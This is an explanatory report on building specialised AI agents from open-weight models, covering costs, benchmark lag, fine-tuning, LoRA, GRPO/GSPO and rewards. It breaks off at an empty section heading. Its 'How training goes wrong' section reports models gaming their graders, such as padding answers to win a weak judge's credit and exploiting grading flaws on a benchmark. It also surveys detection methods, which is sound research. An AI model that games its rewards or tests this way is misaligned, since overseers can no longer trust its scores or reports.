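# Open-weight models as the base for specialised AI agents: costs, market structure and early evidence

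## What open-weight models and specialised agents are

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. The maker of a closed model keeps it private and charges customers to use it over the internet. Companies that sell AI agents for one trade, such as law, software development or customer service, began by renting closed models from a few laboratories. Since 2025, many have instead trained open-weight models further on their trade's tasks. The model is usually the largest direct cost of running an agent, so the switch changes that cost. It also changes which firms depend on which others.

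### Weights, tokens and openness

The models here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text that plausibly follows it. Each model relies on a very long list of numbers called weights. To train a model, its maker has it guess each next piece of text in a huge collection, compares the guess with the actual piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or continue adjusting the weights with their own examples. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, gives a range of sizes from under 1 billion weights to nearly 3 trillion. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, so the largest models need several chips working together.

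Models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a product page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. A company that rents a closed model sends tokens to the provider's service and gets tokens back. It never holds the model file, so if the provider retires the model or raises the price, the company cannot keep running it independently.

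*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which provide the trained weights, from open-source releases, which also provide the training data and code so that others can reproduce the model or study how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Fully open models include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from EleutherAI, though Lambert lists them mainly as research tools. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia has released much of their training data but not all of it.

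A company building an agent can mostly do without the details of how an open-weight model was trained, because it can still adapt the finished model. But it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check whether the training text included questions from published tests, which makes it harder to judge how good open models are. Open-weight models also come with licences, some of which set conditions on commercial use.

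### One request through an agent

A vertical agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work in one trade or business function. It consists of a model, a harness (the software around the model), tools and data.

**Example: a refund for a kettle**

A customer writes to an online kitchenware shop to ask for a refund on a $40 kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. The shop pays a software company for an AI support agent that answers its messages.

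1. The harness receives the message and puts together one long text: standing instructions, the shop's returns policy, a list of the tools available, and the message itself. Say this comes to 20,000 tokens. The harness sends all of it to the model.
2. The model can only produce text, so it cannot look anything up. Its output is a line in an agreed format that names a tool, the order lookup, and the customer's email address. The harness recognises the format, queries the shop's order system, adds the order record to the text and sends the whole text to the model again.
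3. The record shows delivery nine days ago, inside the returns period. The model's second output is a refund request for $40. The harness checks the amount against a limit that the shop has set, passes the request to the shop's payments company, and adds the confirmation to the text.
4. On the third pass the model produces a short apology and a note that the refund is on its way. The harness emails it to the customer and stores a log of the whole exchange.

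The model processed about 61,500 tokens to produce perhaps 1,000, because each pass repeats everything that came before. This repetition is why agents use so many more tokens than chatbots do, though providers often charge less for the repeated tokens. A coding agent may make hundreds of passes on one task.

The data in this example are the returns policy, the order records and the stored log. Over a year, the log accumulates thousands of real requests, each with a record of what the agent did and whether the customer later complained. A company that wants to train its own model needs this kind of data.

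The model is also the easiest part to swap, since the harness can send the same text to a different one. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Google's Gemini agent picks a model for each job based on quality and cost, choosing for now between Google's own Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Swapping usually causes some trouble, because instructions tuned to one model may work less well with another, but it does not require rebuilding the tools or moving the records.

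### The firms in the chain

Five kinds of firm take part in the kettle refund, or could.

- The *model provider* trains general models and sells or releases them. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access; the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases weights.
- The *training service or host* rents out the computers and software for training open models further and for running them. Fireworks and Together are examples: Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran the open model Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and another, GLM-4.7, through Together for its tests.
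- The *application company* builds the harness and sells the finished agent.
- The *tool owner* controls something the agent needs in order to work, here the order system and the payments service.
- The *customer* is the shop, which pays for the result.

Large firms often play more than one of these roles. Amazon, for example, trains models and rents out computers to run other companies' models. Intermediaries have also become valuable. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, and that Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion the next month. OpenRouter connects developers to hundreds of models through one interface, and Hugging Face is the site where most people download open weights.

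Suppose the application company rents a closed model, and the shop pays the company $1.00 for each request the agent settles. At $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with no discount for repeated input, the kettle refund costs 37 cents for input and 3 cents for output. These prices and the rest of the invoice are invented.

| Who receives it | Share of $1.00 | What it pays for |
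|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 40 cents | Tokens in and out |
| Host | 6 cents | Servers for the harness, storage of logs |
| Tool owners | 4 cents | Calls to the order system and the payments service |
| Application company | 50 cents | Salaries, sales, research and any profit |

The application company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving the customer, is 50%. The tool owners' share looks small partly because this invoice excludes the shop's separate subscription to its order system.

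If the application company could run its own model for 10 cents a request, it would save 30 cents. It might keep the savings, which would raise its gross margin to 80%. A rival doing the same might force it to lower its price to the shop. The owner of the order system might notice the higher margin and charge more for access. Some of the money would also have to repay the cost of training the model. In most of these markets, it is unclear who would end up with the 30 cents, and there would be savings to divide only if an open model could do the work.

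### How far open models trail closed ones

Several large open-weight models came out in the second half of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and the weights went up on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, three days after releasing a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Patience notes that the open model runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. The French company Mistral has Large 4. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights that companies can run on their own machines, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

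Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months since the best closed model performed as well as the best open one does now. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so a closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as an open model of the same date. For example, if the closed model handles twelve-hour tasks, the open one handles tasks of about seven hours.

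Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. There is some reason to doubt this, because Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, from October 2025, was about three months, so by that measure the lag had grown slightly.

The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. Raschka measured each open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on Artificial Analysis's progress index and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model replacing it. Ergo, the strongest American open model on the index, was 175 days behind at release. Kimi K3 had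 been 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, had been 130 days behind. The lag at release has stayed within roughly two to six months for the flagship models, and it grows daily between launches. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag is an average, and it varies considerably between tests. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its competitors, and the models rank differently from one test to the next. The figures below are percentages or scores out of 100. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, but the knowledge-work column comes from an independent leaderboard.

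| Model | Common coding test (DeepSWE) | Knowledge work (AutomationBench-AA) | Scientific research (Terminal-Bench Science) | Amazon's held-out software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
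| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

The first and last columns both concern software. Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly seven points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on the common test, but almost 27 points behind on tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training. Amazon chose those tasks and has an interest in Ergo doing well on them, but Ergo also trails both closed models there, by 15 and 20 points. Two explanations for the difference between the tests seem likely. Questions from a well-known test may have been in the training text, or developers may have trained their models on the kinds of task that such tests contain. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell these explanations apart while training data stay secret.

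*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lag further on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months). When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October so that private tests or hidden answers made up 60% of it, the gap between the best open and the best closed model grew from 3 points to 12. Secrecy explains only part of that increase, because the new index also added Terminal-Bench Science, where open models are weakest. That test has a weight of 15% and accounts for nearly 4 of the 12 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5.

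Open models lag well behind closed ones in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. Mozilla found closed models ahead in expert office work, where Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points (on the usual formula, a win in about 63% of direct comparisons). Closed models were also ahead in retrieving several facts from a very long document, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Open models were level or ahead in building web pages. Kimi K3.1 Pro also holds the top score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests in the new Artificial Analysis index.

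An application company's tasks are private almost by definition, so the wider gaps are probably the better guide to what it will see at first. But many of those tasks are easy. Processing a refund, for example, requires none of the physics in the hardest tests. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything sells an agent that builds apps, told Gillin that using the best models for every job is like "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey of the customer-support software maker DevRev reported almost the same accuracy from open and closed models on the company's own benchmark of office tasks. Both run businesses that gain from cheaper models. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while costs fall steeply for any task that an open model has learned to do. All the scores above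 are for general models that no application company has yet trained on its own work.

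## How an open model is trained into a specialist

Suppose the company behind the kettle refund decides to stop renting a model and train its own. It picks an open-weight model as a base, collects tasks like those its customers send, and builds a practice version of the shop where the model can attempt them. After training, it compares the result with the model it currently rents, moves some live requests to the new model, and uses the logs from those requests to prepare the next round of training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* are detailed public accounts of this procedure, the first for a coding agent's model and the second for a legal model. Both companies started from Moonshot's Kimi models.

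### The base and the tasks

A company pays to run its model on every request, so it chooses a base model for running cost as well as skill. Cursor tested candidates on how well they predicted its own code, their knowledge of programming, and how well they kept track of changing values. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

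The base model limits what training can achieve. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained three models of about 8 billion weights on hard mathematics problems, using the same methods for each. With one method, Alibaba's Qwen 3 reached 84%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model called Apertus stayed below 4%. Alibaba had originally trained Qwen 3 on more than twice as much text, but the three models also differ in other ways that could explain the gap. A company can cheaply check a base model before training it by running it on a sample of the company's own tasks. If the model almost never succeeds, training by trial and error has few correct attempts to reinforce.

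A usable task needs a request, the materials to carry it out, and a way to grade the result. The refund company's logs supply the first two. Harvey used no customer data and built about 1,750 tasks from synthetic material, public legal data and the work of human experts. Each task begins with an instruction of around 50 words, written like a request from a law firm partner, and comes with a folder of documents in which the relevant facts are scattered among less useful files.

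### Practice environments

A practice environment is a copy of the workplace in which the model can act without real consequences. For the refund agent, it would contain an order system with invented orders, a payments service that records refunds but moves no money, and a program that plays the customer. The environment has to reset to exactly the same state before each attempt, because the model will try each task repeatedly.

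Cursor gives every attempt its own virtual machine with a full set of programming tools and a browser. Its system can run hundreds of thousands of these machines in a cluster and filters their internet access. In Harvey's environments, the agent searches the folder, reads documents and writes drafts, and the attempt ends when it saves its finished work. An attempt can take more than 1,000 turns.

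Cursor also runs the attempts through the same tools as its product, backed by a duplicate of the product's servers, because a model's results depend heavily on its harness. When Harvey ran the untrained Kimi K3 on a corporate law test in its own harness, the model scored 67.5%, compared with a published 58.8% for the same weights in the test's usual harness. The same change raised Claude Fable 5's result by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%. A model trained in the production harness can learn that harness's formats, tools and limits, while a company that trains in a different harness risks losing some of the gain when it deploys the model.

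Some of what a model learns carries over, however. Fireworks AI, which ran the training for Harvey, reports that Tenet also improved on a contract negotiation test in a harness it had never used.

### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. It works like the original training, except that the tokens the model has to guess are those of the good response. The refund company could train the model to reproduce the tool calls and replies from logs of requests that its agent settled correctly. A few thousand examples can be enough to teach a format or a routine. But the model learns to imitate the examples, so their quality limits how well it performs. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that human examples can keep a model from finding methods that people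 would not use.

Some companies add an earlier stage, in which they train the model on a large amount of text from the specialist field. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 mostly on code at this stage. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor found that versions that predicted its code better after this stage also scored higher after reinforcement learning. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a similar order of stages.

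In distillation, another model generates the training examples. Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's outputs to train several smaller models, which then reasoned better than their ordinary versions. A model can also learn from a selection of its own work. Harvey used this method to train the open model GLM-5.2 for work on company takeovers, where one task can involve 80 million tokens of documents and the main agent has to assign reading to sub-agents. The training used only attempts that had covered the documents well. The share of grading criteria the model met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%, largely because it delegated more.

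A student model that copies a teacher sees only the situations a competent worker gets into, so in long tasks its own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar ones. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student make the attempts while the teacher scores each token. In *SRPO* (2026), which uses this technique as one stage of training, switching to the teacher's own attempts lowered the score from 73.3 to 68.0 on a mathematics contest and from 64.7 to 55.9 on a simulated shopping task. In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team at Kuaishou trained five specialists separately and then used on-policy distillation to combine their skills in one model. Distillation from closed models is also the main subject of a dispute between American and Chinese companies.

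### LoRA: training a small add-on

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. It usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA uses

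W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. (In practice a constant also scales BA.) The width they share is the rank, r. Each unit of rank lets the addition respond to one pattern in the matrix's input and add one pattern to its output. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, B (4,096 by 64) and A (64 by 4,096) have 262,144 each, so LoRA trains 524,288 weights, or one thirty-second of the original number. It saves a smaller share of the computing, because every token still has to pass through W. By Thinking Machines' formula, LoRA needs 2N² + 6Nr multiplications per token for an N by N matrix at rank r, while full fine-tuning needs 3N², so LoRA needs about 70% as many here. Because the LoRA file is small, one server can keep a single copy of the base model in memory along with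 many add-ons, such as one for each customer.

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, using ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each. The two methods learned equally well from small and medium sets of examples. With larger sets, low-rank add-ons reached their capacity and learned more slowly. To match full fine-tuning, LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher and had to be applied to the large layers that hold most of the weights, not just to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

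In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 add-on was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training provides. An attempt that ends in a pass or a fail provides about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers to store them in.

Other comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several, including one from 2022 that gave LoRA and full fine-tuning the same tuning and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random starts. In that comparison, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. In *SRPO*, a rank-128 add-on used about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning and reached 97.8% of its accuracy on a mathematics contest.

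Kazakov and Javat found a more serious problem with high ranks in reinforcement learning. On Qwen 3, accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% for ranks up to 32, slipped to 73.1% at rank 64, and collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines had seen no collapse with the same base model and problems from the same collection. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, length of training and learning-rate schedule. Like Thinking Machines, they found that rank 1 did as well as any other rank. A company that raises the rank as a precaution may therefore make training more likely to fail.

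Both of those studies used mathematics problems with right answers, and LoRA may do worse when grading is finer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models on rewards from graded criteria. With a weak judge, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same (0.295 and 0.296). With the best reward, full fine-tuning rose to 0.330 while LoRA stayed at 0.295. The paper suggests that the LoRA add-on lacked capacity, although a learning rate too low for LoRA could produce the same pattern. In practice, Harvey used LoRA at rank 64 across the whole of Kimi K3, while Cursor trained all the weights of Kimi K2.5.

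### Learning from graded attempts

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The standard method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The model attempts each task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

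advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the kettle refund. The grader checks five things: that the model found the right order, checked the returns period, refunded exactly $40, told the customer when to expect the money, and invented no policy. The rewards below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224.

| Attempt | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
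|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.34 |

Training then makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It does not identify which step made A better, but over thousands of groups, helpful steps appear more often in the better attempts. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

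Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences in score. Suppose three attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent on a minor point. The last attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, more than A got for scoring 0.3 above the mean. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason. Harvey keeps it but has the judge grade near-ties again.

A further correction is necessary because attempts take time, and the weights may have changed before an attempt reaches the training program. The program therefore calculates a ratio: the probability of the text under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It multiplies the advantage by this ratio and clips the ratio to a band around 1, so that no attempt can move the model too far at once. GRPO calculates a ratio for each token. Group sequence policy optimisation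 (GSPO), from Alibaba's model team Qwen, calculates one for the whole response:

ratio = (probability under current weights ÷ probability under old weights)^(1/number of tokens)

If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes twice as likely and the others do not change, GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2 and probably clips it. GSPO instead gives every token a ratio of 2^(1/1000), or about 1.0007. This makes training steadier, and Qwen found that it helped most with mixture-of-experts models, where a small change in the weights can send a token to a different expert and abruptly change its probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GSPO's ratio, like the reward, applies to the whole response.

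*HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and so cannot distinguish one part from another. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a version of GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit may therefore come mainly from how it clips.

### Where the rewards come from

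The simplest grader is a program that tests the result. Guo and colleagues checked mathematical answers against the known solutions and ran code against test cases. With these rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. In the kettle example, a program could check that the practice payments service shows a single $40 refund on the right order. Such tests cost little to run and are consistent, but they cover only what someone wrote a check for, so a rude reply would still pass.

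Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to memos, advice and other work without a single right answer. A rubric lists the points that a good result should contain, and a second model, the judge, marks each one as met or not. The reward is usually the weighted share of points met. Harvey's rubrics average 50 criteria, and its reward also counts the legal issues the agent solved and adds a bonus for a perfect score. Each training step uses eight attempts at each of eight tasks, so the judge marks about 3,200 criteria per step. Using a rubric does not always produce a better model. In *Judging the Judges*, one judge trained a better model by picking the better of two answers without a rubric (0.312 against 0.296), while another trained a better model with the rubric (0.317 against 0.306).

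Real customer outcomes, such as whether the customer wrote back or the shop had to reverse the refund, are closest to what an application company sells. However, they arrive late and often reflect a slow courier or a bad product as much as the agent's work. They can also reward the wrong behaviour, since an agent could please customers by refunding everybody. And a real request happens only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare. Outcomes are probably more useful for choosing which logs to train on and for checking whether a judge's grades predict anything customers care about.

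Companies can also train a model to use less work per task. Cursor subtracts a penalty from the reward for the tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt uses. The penalty grows more slowly as an attempt gets longer, so the same extra work lowers the reward more on easy tasks than on hard ones. Trained this way, Cursor's model learned to make several tool calls at once.

### What having the weights allows

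A closed provider's fine-tuning service typically accepts a file of examples, or in some cases a grader, and trains the model by a method the provider has chosen. The customer then rents the trained model. This may be enough for a company that only needs a fixed format or a tone of voice.

Much of what Cursor did requires the weights. It trained the model on a large body of code before the other training and chose its own version of the learning method. It also trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the finished model faster to run. After every training step, it sent the changed weights to computers in the United States and Europe that were generating new attempts. Each update was only a few gigabytes, even though Cursor was training all of a trillion-weight model. A company with the weights can also record the probability of each token or which experts the router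 picked, and it needs this information to detect and repair some of the failures below.

### How training goes wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training raises this sum, which can happen without any improvement in quality. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, for example, writing longer ones may be the easiest way for the model to raise its score.

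Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with medical and science questions. They trained a small Qwen model with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading closed models check the grades. At regular intervals, they measured how much of the trained model's newly gained credit all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A common error was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

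A strong judge could not make up for incomplete rubrics. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and it is hard to list in advance everything an answer should leave out.

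The training score cannot reveal this problem because it keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a second, stronger judge grade the model on unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps and looks for a growing gap between the two judges' scores. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and measure how probable the same answer would be without the rubric. In all their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the checkers' scores.

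Models can also game tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the grading in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3's base by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Training sometimes produces habits that are merely odd, as when Cursor's model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or at other times used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards or penalties to correct them.

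Training on a narrow set of examples can weaken abilities that the examples do not use. While developing DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues trained an intermediate version on a small set of conversational examples. It followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6%) but scored only 59.0% on the AIME mathematics exam, against R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks brought the next version's AIME score back up to 74.0%.

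Reinforcement learning may do less damage of this kind. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes studies in which it changed a model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. Fireworks AI reports no significant losses for Tenet on tests of legal knowledge and reasoning, but those tests would not show whether the model had become worse at arithmetic or Spanish. A company finds such losses only if it tests skills that it did not train.

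Reinforcement learning usually runs the model in two programs, one that generates attempts quickly and another that calculates the updates. The two round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for each token, which introduces errors into the ratios that GRPO and GSPO use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can send a token to another expert and make the gap in probabilities much larger. Cursor found that using a faster, approximate form of division in one number format made training break down after about a hundred steps. According to Fireworks AI, the warning sign is a rise in clipped tokens, followed by a collapse in the reward.

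A common remedy is router replay, in which the generating program records the experts it used for each token and the training program uses the same ones. Qwen presented GSPO as a way to avoid router replay, but Harvey used both for Tenet.

Training can run out of useful tasks. The model learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all get the same score. As it improves, it passes most of its practice tasks every time, and the remaining ones are often too hard for any attempt to succeed. The reward on practice tasks may also keep rising while the score on unseen ones stays flat, which suggests that the model is learning the particular tasks. Cursor never trains on the same task twice and moves to harder ones as training goes on. For the next version, Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, mainly to get more difficult ones, according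 to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In one type of task, the model has to delete a feature from an application, and a test checks that the rest still works. Synthetic tasks can contain mistakes, so Harvey had human experts review and repair its tasks.

### Testing, deployment and new data

Before switching, the company compares the new model with the one it rents, using the same harness for both and tasks it has kept out of training. Public tests are a poor substitute, partly because their tasks may have been in the models' training data. They can also understate the differences between models. Cursor points out that the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on a well-known coding test, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although the two are further apart on broader tests.

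Cursor built its own test from its engineers' working sessions. The typical task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests Cursor examined, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. Separate tests cover code quality, the handling of vague requests, and whether the model starts editing when the user has only asked a question. Cursor also measures cost and waiting time, and it runs the main test several times to reduce the effect of chance. Small test sets need particular care because each task has a large effect on the score. Harvey keeps 50 contract tasks out of training for testing, so one more success raises the score by two percentage points.

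If the new model does well enough, the company can send it a small share of live requests and keep the rented model for the rest. It can then turn the mistakes that customers notice into new practice tasks, if the customers' contracts allow this use of their data. To switch to a better open model when one comes out, the company has to train again, because an add-on made for one set of weights does not fit another, but it can reuse the tasks, environments and graders.

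## What a specialised agent costs to build and to run

A company that trains its own model pays fixed costs for computing, practice tasks, grading, staff and tests before the first live request. It then pays a running cost for each request, as it would with a rented model, though it hopes this cost will be lower. It pays much of the fixed cost again each time it retrains on a better base model.

### The computing bill for one training run

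Few companies publish what they spent on training, but Harvey gives enough detail for an estimate. It trained Tenet on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months, which is 216,000 chip-hours if the chips ran 24 hours a day for 60 days. The table multiplies those hours by public rental rates from late 2026. Together AI's *Pricing* and Fireworks list their own rates, and the other two rates are from Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing*, which collected them in October.

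| Provider and terms | Price per chip-hour | 216,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Modal, on demand | $7.10 | $1.53 million |
| Together AI, reserved for 31–90 days | $9.89 | $2.14 million |
| Fireworks, on demand | $15.00 | $3.24 million |
| Amazon Web Services, on demand | $17.80 | $3.84 million |

Together AI's rate fits the job best because it applies to reservations of about this length. At that rate, the job would cost $2.1 million. Harvey trained with Fireworks, whose list price is higher. But Fireworks offers lower rates to customers that reserve chips, and it may have given Harvey even better terms as a partner.

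The estimate covers only the chips. It leaves out the tasks, the staff, the ordinary computers that ran the agents' tools, and perhaps the judge model and trial runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of the research computing at the model developers it studied went on work other than final training runs. If the same held at Harvey, and the two months covered only the final run, the full computing bill would be more than $4.3 million.

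A company with a smaller job can pay by the token instead of renting chips. For reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, Fireworks charges, per million tokens, $10.87 for new text the model reads, $2.17 for text it has already read, $27.11 for text it writes and $32.55 for text used in the weight update. An attempt that has 100 turns and ends with 150,000 tokens, 25,000 of them written by the model, would cost about $23, including $16 for rereading earlier text. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would cost $232,000. Harvey ran slightly more than 10,000 attempts per training epoch but has not published the number of epochs. Several epochs, or longer attempts, would bring the total close to the estimate from chip-hours. The same 10,000 attempts on Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights, would cost $38,000.

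Supervised fine-tuning is far cheaper, because the examples already exist and the model doesn't have to generate any. If the refund company trained three times on 5,000 logs of 20,000 tokens each, it would pay for 300 million tokens. At Together AI's prices, that costs $315 for Qwen 3.8 27B, $4,500 for Kimi K2.6 and $12,000 for GLM-5.2. Part of the price of a training service is for convenience. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that, for small models, Thinking Machines' service costs two to four times as much as renting the chips directly, although the article appears on the blog of a company that rents out chips.

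### What the company avoids by starting from a base model

Pre-training, the first general training of a model, takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to process the token and four to work out the adjustments. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights that a token uses count. *Kimi K2* gives the two numbers needed for the predecessor of the models above: *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens. That makes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars with this formula:

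cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate assumes an H800 chip that has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, runs at 15% to 35% of that speed in practice, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle values put the pre-training of Kimi K2 at 3.3 million chip-hours and $7.5 million, within a range of $3.6 million to $16.7 million. The same method gives about $28 million for Thinking Machines' open model Inkling, which has 41 billion active weights and was trained on more than 45 trillion tokens, according to Doubleword's *Inkling*.

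Harvey's $2.1 million is surprisingly large next to $7.5 million, partly because the B300 rate is more than four times Epoch AI's middle rate for the older H800. Kimi K3 also has nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2, so the base model that Harvey used probably cost its maker much more. The costliest training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. These figures exclude failed experiments and salaries, which a base model's maker pays for but its users do not.

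Some companies tried to make general models and gave up. Forrester reports that Databricks stopped work on its DBRX model because costs stayed too high, and that ServiceNow stopped updating its model in favour of other companies' models.

### Tasks, grading and staff

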